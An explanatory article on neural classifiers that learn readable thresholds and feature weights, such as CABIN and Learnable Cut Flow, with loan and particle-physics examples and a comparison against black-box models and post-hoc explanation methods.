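# Neural classifiers that show their thresholds and feature weights, and how they compare with black-box models

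## What it means for a classifier to show its rules

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes, such as loan applicants who will repay or default, or patients who do or don't have a disease. A neural network is a kind of classifier made of many simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside these units until the outputs match a set of examples with known answers as closely as possible. Most trained networks assign a class without giving a reason that a person can read. Some researchers build them differently, so that a person can read off the value at which each input changes the result and how much each input counts. One can measure whether those displayed numbers describe what the network computes, and how much accuracy is lost by making it readable.

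Most of this work concerns tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a feature, meaning a measured input such as age or income. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that the columns of a table, unlike the pixels of a picture, have no natural order, so swapping two of them loses no information. A big network therefore has no spatial pattern to exploit, and models that treat each feature separately stay competitive. The columns also tend to mean something to the people who use them, as blood pressure does to a doctor, while a single pixel does not.

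### One applicant, three classifiers

Suppose a lender knows three things about each applicant: the share of income that goes on debt, the number of recent late payments, and the average age of the applicant's accounts. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models on similar features using logistic regression, a form of weighted sum, and gives interpretability as a reason.

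The lender might use a list of rules that approves a loan if debt takes less than 40% of income, there is at most one late payment, and the accounts are at least three years old on average. Each of those values is a threshold, the point at which a rule's result changes. The debt threshold is the same for every applicant, so someone with debt at 42%, no late payments and twelve-year-old accounts fails on debt alone. Anyone can check that and see that 39% would have been enough.

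Or the lender might use a points system. Each applicant starts with 30 points, gains 2 for each year of account age, and loses 1 for each percentage point of debt and 10 for each late payment. The lender approves any total above zero. The same applicant now scores 30 + 24 − 42 = 12 and gets the loan. A reader can check the sum and see that one late payment cancels five years of account age. But debt no longer has a single threshold, because the limit is 54% for this applicant and 36% for someone with three-year-old accounts and no late payments.

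A multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, chains many such sums together. Each unit in its first layer computes its own weighted sum of the features and passes the result through a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs, until the last produces a final score. A reader can inspect every weight but learns little from any single one, because its effect on the decision depends on which other units output zero for that applicant. More debt could lower one person's score and raise another's. The reader can still experiment by entering 42%, then 41%, and seeing whether the decision changes.

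Particle physicists face the same choice, and they call a threshold a cut. In *Learning Selection Cuts With Gradients*, Hance and Robles (2025) simulated a search for supersymmetry, a proposed family of undiscovered particles. Before training, they kept only collisions with two leptons (electrons or their heavier relatives), a jet of particles with more than 100 GeV of momentum perpendicular to the beam, and more than 300 GeV of missing energy, the imbalance left by undetected particles. A collision that fails one cut is excluded, whereas in a weighted sum a promising value for one feature can make up for a poor value for another, as it did for the loan applicant.

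Hance and Robles accept that separate cuts will rarely match a method that exploits correlations between features. They still like cuts, partly because physicists can relate them to a physical process, and partly because a set of cuts encloses one connected box in the space of possible measurements. A deep network often accepts many separate regions whose borders depend on details of the training. This matters when the training collisions come from a simulation that may not model the detector perfectly.

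### The opaque opponents

A black-box model has a computation too large or tangled for a person to follow. On tabular data, the usual examples are the multilayer perceptron and boosted trees. A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each step until it reaches an answer. Boosting trains many small trees in sequence, each to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. Seet and colleagues report that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on tabular data, so they are the most important black-box models to compare with a readable model.

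*Learnable cut flow for high energy physics* (Li and Sun, 2025) compares a network that learns cuts with a boosted tree model and a perceptron, both small by current standards. The boosted model has 100 trees, each at most three splits deep, which allows up to 700 thresholds. The perceptron has six input features and five hidden layers of 16, 32, 64, 32 and 16 units, for a total of 5,393 adjustable numbers. A classifier built from thresholds can still be opaque. Each threshold in the boosted model is as easy to read as the lender's 40% debt limit, but the classification depends on the sum of the outputs of 100 trees.

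### How to score a classifier

Physicists call the class they are looking for signal and everything else background. The same terms work for loans, where defaulters are signal and other borrowers are background. When a classifier produces a score, someone has to pick a working point, the score above which the classifier accepts a case as signal. The table shows one imaginary classifier at two working points, on a test set of 1,000 signal and 1,000 background cases.

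| | Loose working point | Strict working point |
|---|---|---|
| Signal accepted | 800 | 500 |
| Background accepted | 100 | 4 |
| Signal efficiency | 80% | 50% |
| Background efficiency | 10% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 74.8% |
| Significance, for 1,000 signal among 1,000,000 background | 2.5 | 7.9 |

Signal efficiency and background efficiency are the shares of signal and background cases that the classifier accepts. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right. At the loose working point, it accepts 800 signals and rejects 900 background cases, so it gets 1,700 out of 2,000 right.

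Significance, in its simplest form, is the accepted signal divided by the square root of the accepted background. The square root is roughly the size of the random fluctuation in a background count, so the ratio measures how far the signal stands out from the noise. Real collisions are mostly background, not an even split. If 1,000 signal collisions are mixed with a million background collisions, the loose working point accepts 800 signal and 100,000 background collisions, for a significance of about 2.5 (800/316). The strict one accepts 500 signal and 4,000 background collisions, for a significance of about 7.9 (500/63). A physicist would choose the strict one, although it is ten points less accurate. These numbers are invented, but Li and Sun found the same pattern when they compared two ways of combining learned cuts on six synthetic datasets, assuming a million background collisions for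 every signal collision. On five of the six, the less accurate set of cuts had the higher significance.

All these figures change with the working point, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots signal efficiency against background efficiency as the working point varies. The area under it is the chance that a random signal case scores higher than a random background case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On Hance and Robles's supersymmetry data, a weighted sum of seven features reached 0.69 and a network with two hidden layers reached 0.85, which is a large gap. A bare list of cuts produces no score, so it gives only one pair of efficiencies unless someone changes the cuts.

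### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

There are two ways to explain a classifier's decisions. A model is interpretable by design if its own computation is meant to be readable, as with the lender's list. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes the difference formally. Training selects a function from a set of candidates. Interpretable design restricts that set to functions a person can follow. The post-hoc approach leaves the set unchanged and then fits a second, simpler function to approximate the one that training selected.

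SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method, takes a single prediction and divides its difference from the average prediction among the features. A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction. For example, it might show that the applicant would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. When a second function is used to explain a black box, it also has to be checked against the black box. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call agreement with the black box fidelity, and distinguish it from accuracy, which is agreement with the truth.

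*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong" because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people it covers, and nobody knows which ones. Even an explanation with high agreement can reproduce the model's predictions from different features. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation that mentions only race might match the predictions quite well, even though the model doesn't use race.

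Rudin also denies that black boxes are generally much more accurate when the features are meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models to find and correct faults in the data brought larger gains. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin concludes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

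COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for a comparison with neural networks. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The example shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate, but it provides little evidence about how much accuracy complexity adds.

The main reply is that post-hoc explanations are approximations but can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note that human experts' stated reasons often fail to match the process behind their judgments, yet people still rely on them. Scientists also gain understanding from idealised models that are literally false. The paper cites some experiments in which explanations helped doctors and others in which they made people rely too heavily on the machine. *Explainability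 Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) adds that nobody can retrofit an interpretable design to a system that is already running, so a post-hoc explainer may be the only option.

This seems right, but it mostly answers a stronger claim than the one Rudin needs. If an equally accurate readable model is available, a useful approximate explanation is no reason to prefer the black box. Much therefore depends on how often such a model is available. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports one comparison. The black box reached an AUC of 0.917, an additive model, whose score is a sum of separate curves, reached 0.900, and a predictor derived from SHAP explanations of the black box reached 0.895. The paper interprets this as a real loss of accuracy for the readable model and as mild support for the black box with explanations attached.

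The black box ranks cases slightly better. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one signal and one background case, it puts about 17 more in the right order. The 0.895 shows that the explanations contain most of the useful information about the outcome, but they may still not describe the black box's computation, as Rudin's arrest example illustrates.

### Displayed, faithful, usable

"Interpretable" tends to cover three properties at once: the model displays a rule, the display is faithful (it matches what the model computes), and a person can use the rule. A classifier can have any one of these without the others.

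Rudin treats interpretable models as faithful by construction. This is true of the lender's list, because the list displayed is the computation itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that every model described as interpretable is faithful. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that assigns each word a weight. Many researchers read those weights as a built-in account of which words mattered, until experiments cast doubt on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg want built-in explanations to be tested in the same way as post-hoc ones, and they want faithfulness measured by degree, because one can always find a counterexample to strict faithfulness. Their warning applies to neural classifiers that display their thresholds and weights. For instance, a network that trains with smooth approximations of its thresholds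 may display a sharp threshold that it only roughly computes.

An explanation's usefulness to people is not evidence that it is faithful to the system's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

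A faithful display is not necessarily usable. In Lipton's strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take the inputs and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. A long enough rule list fails that test, and Lipton suggests that it could be less transparent than a compact neural network. What counts as reasonable depends on the reader. Guidotti and colleagues contrast someone responding to an imminent disaster, who needs a simple explanation, with a loan officer who has time for a fuller one, and they note that domain experts sometimes prefer the larger model. Faithfulness and usability also require different evidence. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) argues that analysis or measurement can settle whether a model meets a formal definition of interpretability, while a claim that people can predict its behaviour on new inputs needs a study with human participants.

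A displayed weight describes only the model, even when it is faithful and easy to read. Lipton describes a linear model that predicts flu risk. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Either weight would be correct for its own model, but a reader who took it as a fact about vaccines could be badly misled.

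## How a network learns a threshold

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the known answers. At each of many steps, it calculates a gradient for every adjustable number, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. It then moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving a number unchanged if its gradient is zero.

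A hard threshold almost always has a gradient of zero. Suppose a network is learning the lender's debt limit, currently 40% of income, and the nearest applicants have debts of 38% and 42%. Moving the limit to 40.1% changes nobody's result, so the loss stays the same. The loss changes only when the limit passes an applicant, and there it jumps. A limit of 45% might halve the lender's errors, but the gradient at 40% is zero, so it doesn't show which way to move the limit. *Differentiating a HEP Analysis Pipeline within the Scikit-HEP Software Ecosystem* (Aly and Gerlach, 2025) describes the same obstacle for cuts in particle physics, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the cut itself.

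### Replacing the step with a curve

The usual remedy is the sigmoid or logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0. For a feature x, Hance and Robles replace the hard threshold with

score = σ(n(wx + b))

where w is a weight, b is a number called the bias, and n is the steepness. (Their printed formula for the logistic function has a minus sign in the denominator where it needs a plus.) Li and Sun use the same replacement for their learnable cuts.

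The threshold is x = −b/w, where wx + b = 0 and the score is 0.5. If w is positive, values above the threshold score higher than 0.5, and if w is negative, values below it do. The steepness n doesn't appear in −b/w, so raising it sharpens the curve without moving the threshold. Some researchers write the same curve as σ((x − a)/τ), where a is the threshold and τ is a temperature, the inverse of steepness. *Trainable Bitwise Soft Quantization for Input Feature Compression* (2026) uses this form and notes that rounding the score to 0 or 1 gives back the hard rule.

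Suppose the average applicant spends 35% of income on debt, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Subtracting 35 and dividing by 10 standardizes the feature, so the 40% limit becomes 0.5. Setting w = −1 and b = 0.5 produces that limit, since −b/w = 0.5. The negative weight means that less debt is better. The last two columns of the table show how fast each applicant's score changes as b changes, which is n × score × (1 − score).

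| Debt | Hard rule | Score, n = 1 | Score, n = 15 | Gradient, n = 1 | Gradient, n = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 38% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 39.5% | 1 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 3.27 |
| 42% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 55% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

At n = 1, the soft rule gives similar scores to applicants at 38% and 42%, and it gives the applicant at 55% a score of 0.18. At n = 15, it differs noticeably from the hard rule only near the limit. Only applicants within about two percentage points of 40% score between 0.05 and 0.95. At n = 1, that band extends 29 points on each side of 40% and includes almost everyone.

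The gradient columns show a drawback of high steepness. At n = 15, the applicants at 25% and 55% have almost no influence on where the limit moves, and only people near the current limit affect training. If the limit starts in a region with no applicants, it may never move. Watts (2024), in *Differentiable Programming*, plotted this for a cut on artificial data and found that the gradient disappeared once the cut was below about −15 or above 15. The simplest fix, which Watts used, is to start the cut in the middle of the data.

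### CABIN, step by step

Hance and Robles call their method CABIN, for "cuts as biases in networks". They test it on simulated collisions, 88,000 with sleptons (the supersymmetric partners of leptons) and 33,000 with pairs of W bosons, which leave similar traces in the detector. They train the network on 80% of these collisions, using seven features, including missing energy, the momentum of the leading jet and the separation between the two leptons.

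Each feature goes to its own node, which computes a soft threshold. Hance and Robles standardize every feature and start each bias at 0, so every cut begins at the feature's average value. They prefer to fix the weights at 1 or −1. The weight then shows only whether the cut is a minimum or a maximum, and the bias gives the threshold, apart from its sign. Fixing the weights also prevents the network from softening its own thresholds during training, which it could otherwise do because the steepness depends only on the product of n and w.

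The network multiplies the seven node outputs to get a score for the collision. A collision scores near 0 if it clearly fails any one cut, and near 1 only if it comfortably passes all seven. With several thresholds, the soft and hard rules can give different results, even after rounding. A collision that fails a cut has at least one factor below 0.5, so its product is also below 0.5 and both rules reject it. But a collision that narrowly passes all seven cuts might have seven factors of 0.9, whose product is 0.48, so the hard cuts accept it but the rounded score rejects it. A collision that clears all seven cuts by the same margin scores above 0.5 only if that margin is more than about 0.15 standard deviations at n = 15, or 2.3 at n = 1. Consistent with this, Hance and Robles report in the preprint that every collision that failed a cut scored below 0.5, and the vast majority of those that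 passed all seven scored above it.

They chose n = 15 because the scores then add up to roughly the number of collisions that pass the hard cuts, while the gradients remain usable. The loss depends on this. Its main part is

loss = α(target signal efficiency − estimated signal efficiency)² + β(estimated background efficiency)

with α typically 10 and β typically 0.1. The estimated signal efficiency is the average score of the signal collisions, and the background estimate works the same way. If the scores were a poor guide to the cuts, the network would aim for one efficiency and deliver another.

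Even with perfect estimates, the network would stop slightly short of the target. Setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives a shortfall of β/(2α), or 0.005, times the rate at which background efficiency rises with signal efficiency. If the next percentage point of signal adds two points of background, the network stops one point early. In one of the preprint's tests, Hance and Robles set a target of 93% and got cuts that accepted 92%. They attribute the difference to this competition between the two terms and expect users to tune α and β.

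The published paper describes the loss as convex because neither term can be negative, but a non-negative function isn't necessarily convex. A convex loss has no false minimum where training could get stuck. This loss is convex as a function of the two efficiencies, but training adjusts thresholds, and the efficiencies are not convex functions of those.

A physicist often wants cuts for several working points, so CABIN trains 13 of these networks together, with targets from 1% to 95%. A further term in the loss links them. For each feature it compares a bias b with the biases for the next lower and next higher targets, and adds a penalty of

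(b − midpoint of the neighbours)² / ((distance between the neighbours)² + 0.1)

If the neighbouring biases are 0.2 and 0.6, the penalty is zero for a bias of 0.4, 0.15 for 0.6, and 1.38 for 1.0. The thresholds therefore tend to move in one direction as the target rises. A much weaker term penalizes thresholds far from the average.

### Results and objections

The published paper compares CABIN with three other methods on the supersymmetry data. One is TMVA kCuts, a common tool among physicists at the Large Hadron Collider. Hance and Robles ran it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best of many candidate cuts. CABIN, kCuts and a weighted sum of the seven features all reached an AUC of 0.72, while 500 boosted trees, each up to three splits deep, reached 0.83. For CABIN and kCuts, the AUC is calculated from the hard cuts at the various targets, so the soft scores don't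 contribute to it.

Gradient descent therefore found cuts about as good as the older search did, and both were well behind the black box. CABIN's cuts, however, change smoothly as the target changes, whereas those from kCuts, which tunes each target separately, vary considerably. Wouter Verkerke, a referee for the journal, asked why, and in the second round of review Hance and Robles credited the smoothness term.

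The loss forces neighbouring targets to have similar thresholds, so the smooth curves don't prove that a fresh sample of collisions would produce the same thresholds again. In the first round of reports on Hance and Robles, an anonymous referee asked for a test of this with independent training samples, but the published paper doesn't include one.

The preprint contains results that the published paper omits. One dataset had 20,000 cases with ten unrelated features, each following a bell curve. A weighted sum of the features separated signal from background almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. Hance and Robles trained cuts on the same dataset with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Those cuts accepted 93% of signal and 5% of background (3% according to a figure caption). They did worse than the weighted sum because they rejected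 a signal case for a single bad value.

On the supersymmetry data, cuts trained with cross-entropy accepted 67% of signal and 41% of background. In terms of significance, that is barely worth doing: 0.67 divided by the square root of 0.41 is 1.05, a gain of 5% over accepting everything. The linked networks found better cuts, and Hance and Robles suspect that the cross-entropy version got stuck in a local minimum, a set of cuts that no small change improves. The features held much more information than the cuts extracted, as the two-layer network's AUC of 0.85 shows. (The weighted sum's AUC rose from 0.69 in the preprint to 0.72 in the published version.)

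An anonymous referee called the bell-curve data too trivial, and another referee, Verkerke, pointed out that the near-perfect scores resulted from the means and widths Hance and Robles had picked. Verkerke suggested adding a case of intermediate difficulty, with correlated bell curves, which would have helped to show how much of the cuts' weakness comes from correlation. Hance and Robles instead removed the artificial data and added the comparisons with kCuts and boosted trees that the anonymous referee had requested.

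Verkerke also doubted that anyone needs optimised single cuts, because boosted trees have been standard for at least a decade, the supersymmetry problem is too complex to be a natural target for simple cuts, and physicists usually choose the cuts in event generators and triggers from physical insight. The response cited recent searches at the collider that do use cuts. Verkerke found the method most promising as one adjustable stage in a longer analysis.

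### Narrowing the gap between soft and hard

A network trained with soft thresholds may behave differently when it is used with hard ones. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) separates three possible sources of loss in networks that must choose a logical operation for each unit. Training may fail to find the best soft model, the best soft model may outperform any hard one, and converting the trained soft model to a hard one may change its results. The paper adds that even if conversion doesn't change the results, the hard model it produces may not be the best one available. The same applies to thresholds, so a debt limit that balances everyone's soft scores may not be the limit that produces the fewest mistakes.

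One way to narrow the gap is to raise the steepness during training, which is called annealing. *Hide-and-Seek* (2020) describes a version that starts with a steepness of 1 and increases it slightly as training proceeds. Early on, every case has some influence on the threshold, and by the end the curve is close to a step. Watts suggested annealing for cuts too, because the final analysis would apply them as hard cuts.

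Moayyedi and Yang (2026) measured the effect in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* before applying the method to bridge maintenance. They generated 10,000 points with two features and four classes, and trained a decision tree with 63 soft thresholds, each on a weighted sum of the features. Then they replaced the soft thresholds with hard ones. The table gives test accuracy, with the paper's temperatures converted to steepness.

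| Steepness during training | Soft model | Hard model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 throughout | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 100 throughout | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Raised from 0.01 to 100 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Raised from 1 to 100 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

With the steepness fixed at 1, the conversion lowered accuracy by 7.25 points, or 145 of the 2,000 test cases. Fixing it at 100 shrank this gap but produced a worse model, because the gradients were unreliable. Raising it from 1 to 100 during training gave the best hard model and a gap of a single test case. Starting at 0.01 instead closed the gap just as well but left accuracy 11 points lower. These results come from only one artificial dataset, but they show that a small gap doesn't imply a good model.

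The straight-through estimator computes every output with the hard threshold, so the loss reflects the real decisions, but it computes the gradients as if the threshold were smooth. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who used a straight line as the substitute. The resulting gradient is biased. According to the 2013 paper, it still has the right sign in a network with a single layer of such units, but it may not with more layers. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) uses the slope of the sigmoid instead of a straight line. At a steepness of 1, this method would output 0 for the applicant with 42% debt and still pass back a gradient of about 0.25.

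The mismatch can push training in the wrong direction. *AAC* (2026), a paper on shortest-path search, gives an example with two options, worth 2 and −1, where the goal is to maximize the absolute value of the result. A soft model that gives the first option a share p gets |3p − 1|. At p = 0.4 this grows with p, with a gradient of +3. The hard model picks the second option, because its share is larger, and gets |−1|. The straight-through gradient multiplies the slope of the absolute value at −1, which is −1, by the slope of 3p − 1, which is 3, and gets −3. Training therefore lowers p, even though the first option has the larger absolute value.

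How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Deep Learning as a Mixed Convex-Combinatorial Optimization Problem* (2017) reports that the estimator tends to work quite well, though without a rigorous explanation of why, and that its errors compound as the number of layers grows. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) had good results with deep networks of logical operations. Ordinarily, each unit in such a network is trained as a weighted mixture of 16 operations, such as AND and OR, and afterwards keeps only the one with the largest weight. This change can lower accuracy by 3%. Yousefi and colleagues made each unit choose one operation during training, using random noise and straight-through gradients. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, this removed 98% of the gap between the network in training and the final one, and made training up to 4.5 times faster. Part of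 the improvement came from the noise. When they used the noise without the straight-through estimator, the network learned slightly faster but had a larger gap.

Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, are more critical of straight-through training because it evaluates one function and optimises another. They build decision trees from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so that the two functions are the same. For trees that predict numbers, their earlier version used the straight-through estimator and was less accurate than TAO, a leading method for training trees, on 60% of benchmarks. The new version doesn't use the estimator and was more accurate than TAO on 80%. It also trains several branches of the tree for each case instead of one, so removing the estimator's bias may not account for the whole improvement.

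A third approach treats each cut as random, so that a collision passes with some probability, and estimates how the average result changes with the cut. *Branches of a Tree* (2023) develops such methods for particle physics and warns that one common type gives very noisy gradients. Watts considered this approach but concluded that for simple cuts the average just reproduces the soft score.

### Cuts as part of a longer analysis

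Physicists often apply cuts to reduce a huge dataset, then train a network on what remains. The cuts and the network have separate goals, although a good cut depends on what the network can do afterwards. Watts trained the two together on artificial data with two features. The background points were centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 9 in each direction, and the signal points were centred on (1.5, 2.0) with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each case's score was the product of the outputs of two soft cuts, one per feature, and a five-layer network.

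The first attempts went wrong because of softmax, a common final step that rescales outputs so that they add up to 1. This makes each output depend on all the others, so a low score from a cut no longer works as a rejection. The network learned to overcompensate for the cuts, and training drifted towards values that made no sense. Watts solved this by applying softmax to the network's output alone, then multiplying the result by the cuts.

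Training finished with cuts at −1.85 and −1.81. Watts writes that these removed a great deal of background and also some signal. The loss of signal is hard to reconcile with the stated distributions. If the cuts are minimums, they lie about seven standard deviations below the centre of the signal, so hard cuts there would keep practically all of the signal and a third of the background. Watts mentions unexplained artefacts in the training, and the soft slopes may have reduced the signal's scores where hard cuts would not. The experiment shows that joint training can run, but does not compare it with choosing the cuts first.

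Aly and Gerlach used real collision data, made public by the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, to search for the Z′ boson, a hypothetical heavy particle. They made every stage of the analysis smooth, from the cuts to the final statistical test, and trained the cuts applied to missing energy, total transverse energy and a score that identifies jets from bottom quarks. After 50 steps, which took about two minutes, the expected significance was roughly 50% higher than with the original cuts. Those cuts came from a training workshop, however, and a published search might leave less room for improvement. The statistical model is also simplified, and Aly and Gerlach give no figure for the same selection with hard cuts.

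### Why an ordinary shallow network struggles with a box

Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, asked how well an ordinary network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can reproduce the box enclosed by a set of cuts. The answer depends on whether the network must match the box's decisions or its scores, which are 1 inside and 0 outside.

Kumar measures the complexity of a score by its Radon total variation, which corresponds to the smallest total weight a shallow network needs to produce it, with any number of units. With one feature, this is the total change in the curve's slope. A sigmoid of steepness n starts flat, reaches a slope of n/4 and flattens again, so its total is n/2, which is 0.5 at n = 1 and 7.5 at n = 15. A hard step has an infinite total, so a shallow network with limited total weight can't get arbitrarily close to one, even with unlimited units.

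With several features, softening the thresholds still leaves the complexity infinite. Kumar proves this for any product of two or more sigmoids on different features, at any steepness, and CABIN's score is such a product. The complexity is infinite partly because the proof covers unlimited space. Real data have a limited range, and a smooth score that fades to zero outside that range has finite complexity, though it may be very large. A box with hard thresholds has infinite complexity whether or not the range is limited. Blurring the box evenly in all directions makes its complexity finite, but Kumar's upper bound then grows exponentially with the number of features.

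Matching the decisions is easier. Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that equals 1 inside the box and falls below 1 outside it, so accepting only cases with a score of 1 recovers the box exactly. This is delicate in practice because a case just outside the box scores only slightly less than 1; Kumar draws the boundary in a figure at 1 − 10⁻¹². But the construction proves that a shallow network can make the same decisions as a set of cuts even though its score has a different shape, so perfect agreement on decisions is not evidence that the network's score rises and falls at the same thresholds.

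Kumar also trained shallow networks with between 8 and 256 hidden units on a box with five features. An estimate of complexity based on the squared weights rose from 24 for the smallest network to 375 for the largest, and Kumar presents this increase as necessary for a better fit. This is weaker evidence than the proofs, because a larger network has more weights to add up, so its total could rise without any improvement in fit.

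## How thresholds are combined into a decision

A classifier that has learned a threshold for each feature still needs a rule for combining the yes-or-no answers into one decision. Physicists usually require a collision to pass every cut, and CABIN imitates this by multiplying its soft scores. Li and Sun's network, the Learnable Cut Flow (LCF), also requires passing every cut, but it offers two ways of training the cuts. On one artificial dataset, their accuracies differ by more than 12 percentage points, and simple arithmetic explains nearly all of the difference.

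### A lower and an upper threshold

CABIN gives each feature one threshold, so it can learn a minimum or a maximum but not both. LCF gives each feature two, one on either side of a centre that a person chooses after looking at the data. Each is a soft threshold with its own weight and bias, so it can be a minimum or a maximum. The loss for the lower threshold includes only cases below the centre, and the loss for the upper threshold includes only cases above it.

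Suppose good borrowers usually have between two and eight credit accounts, and the lender sets the centre at five. Among applicants with fewer than five accounts, those with more accounts repay more often, so the lower threshold becomes a minimum of about two. Above five the pattern reverses, so the upper threshold becomes a maximum of about eight. Li and Sun call this the middle case. In the edge case the signal lies outside the two thresholds, and in the left and right cases it lies on one side of a single threshold.

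After training, LCF determines which case applies to each feature. A threshold is valid only if its boundary falls on its own side of the centre. If only one threshold is valid, LCF uses that one. If both are valid and point the same way, an example must satisfy both. If they point in opposite directions, the feature is a middle case or an edge case. If both are invalid on a two-sided feature, LCF treats it as an edge case whose two ranges overlap, so every value passes and a useless feature does no harm. The displayed cut therefore depends on these rules, which Li and Sun derived from their experimental results, as well as on the trained numbers.

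One of Li and Sun's artificial features shows how the rules work. The signal and background follow bell curves centred on −2 and 2 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 2, and Li and Sun set the feature's centre at −2. The curves cross at 0, and both thresholds should end up near there. The lower threshold is then invalid because it is above the centre. The upper threshold is valid, so the final rule accepts values below 0.

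### Training the cuts separately or in sequence

In LCF's parallel strategy, each cut trains on all the data, as if its feature were the only one used for the decision. The total loss is the sum of the cuts' losses. LCF doesn't require an example to pass every cut until it combines the results, so each cut's loss doesn't depend on what the other cuts will reject.

The sequential strategy puts the features in order and trains each cut on the cases that the previous cut accepted. A network can't easily delete cases during training, because its layers need data of a fixed shape. LCF therefore keeps the rejected cases but multiplies their loss by zero, so they don't affect the later cuts. Li and Sun call this multiplier a mask. Because the mask is a hard 0 or 1, no gradient passes through it. Training can therefore adjust a later cut to suit an earlier one, but it doesn't loosen an earlier cut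 to allow for the later ones.

CABIN's thresholds adapt to one another because its loss uses the product of all the soft scores. If one feature's score is s, the product changes with that feature's bias at a rate of n(1 − s) times the product. A collision that clearly fails another cut has a product near zero, so it barely influences this feature's threshold. The effect resembles LCF's mask, but it is gradual, and every cut affects all the others, not just later ones.

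### Four features and six rules

Suppose a classifier has four features that are independent within each class, and half of the cases are signal. On each feature, signal and background follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are two standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the means accepts 84.1% of signal and 15.9% of background, so classifying by any one feature gives the right answer 84.1% of the time.

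The parallel strategy would learn these four halfway thresholds and require a case to pass them all. A signal case passes all four with probability 0.841⁴, or 50.1%, and a background case with probability 0.159⁴, or 0.06%. Accuracy is the average of 50.1% and 99.94%, which is 75.0%. Adding three features, each as informative as the first, therefore lowers accuracy by nine percentage points.

| Rule | Signal kept | Background kept | Accuracy |
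|---|---|---|---|
| One feature alone | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| All four, halfway thresholds | 50.1% | 0.06% | 75.0% |
| All four, each threshold set for the survivors of the earlier ones | 79.8% | 2.8% | 88.5% |
| All four, every threshold one standard deviation looser | 91.2% | 6.3% | 92.5% |
| Any three of four, halfway thresholds | 87.9% | 1.4% | 93.2% |
| Sum of the four features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

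Accepting cases that pass at least three of the four cuts raises accuracy to 93.2% without changing any thresholds. A signal case is now rejected only if it fails the cuts on at least two features, while a background case must still pass three cuts to be accepted.

The sequential row shows the effect of masking. The cases that pass the first cut contain 5.3 signal cases for each background case, so the most accurate second threshold is 0.83 standard deviations looser than halfway. The third and fourth are looser than halfway by 1.23 and 1.49 standard deviations. But the first cut does not move, and later cuts cannot recover the 15.9% of the signal that it rejects. Loosening all four thresholds by one standard deviation gives 92.5% accuracy, which is about the best that moving them all by the same amount can achieve.

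For bell curves like these, the most accurate rule is to add up the four features, each measured from its halfway point. The centres of the two classes are then four standard deviations apart instead of two, and accuracy reaches 97.7%. Reducing each feature to a yes or no lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, to 93.2%, because a case that barely passes a cut then counts the same as one that passes easily.

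### The same pattern in LCF

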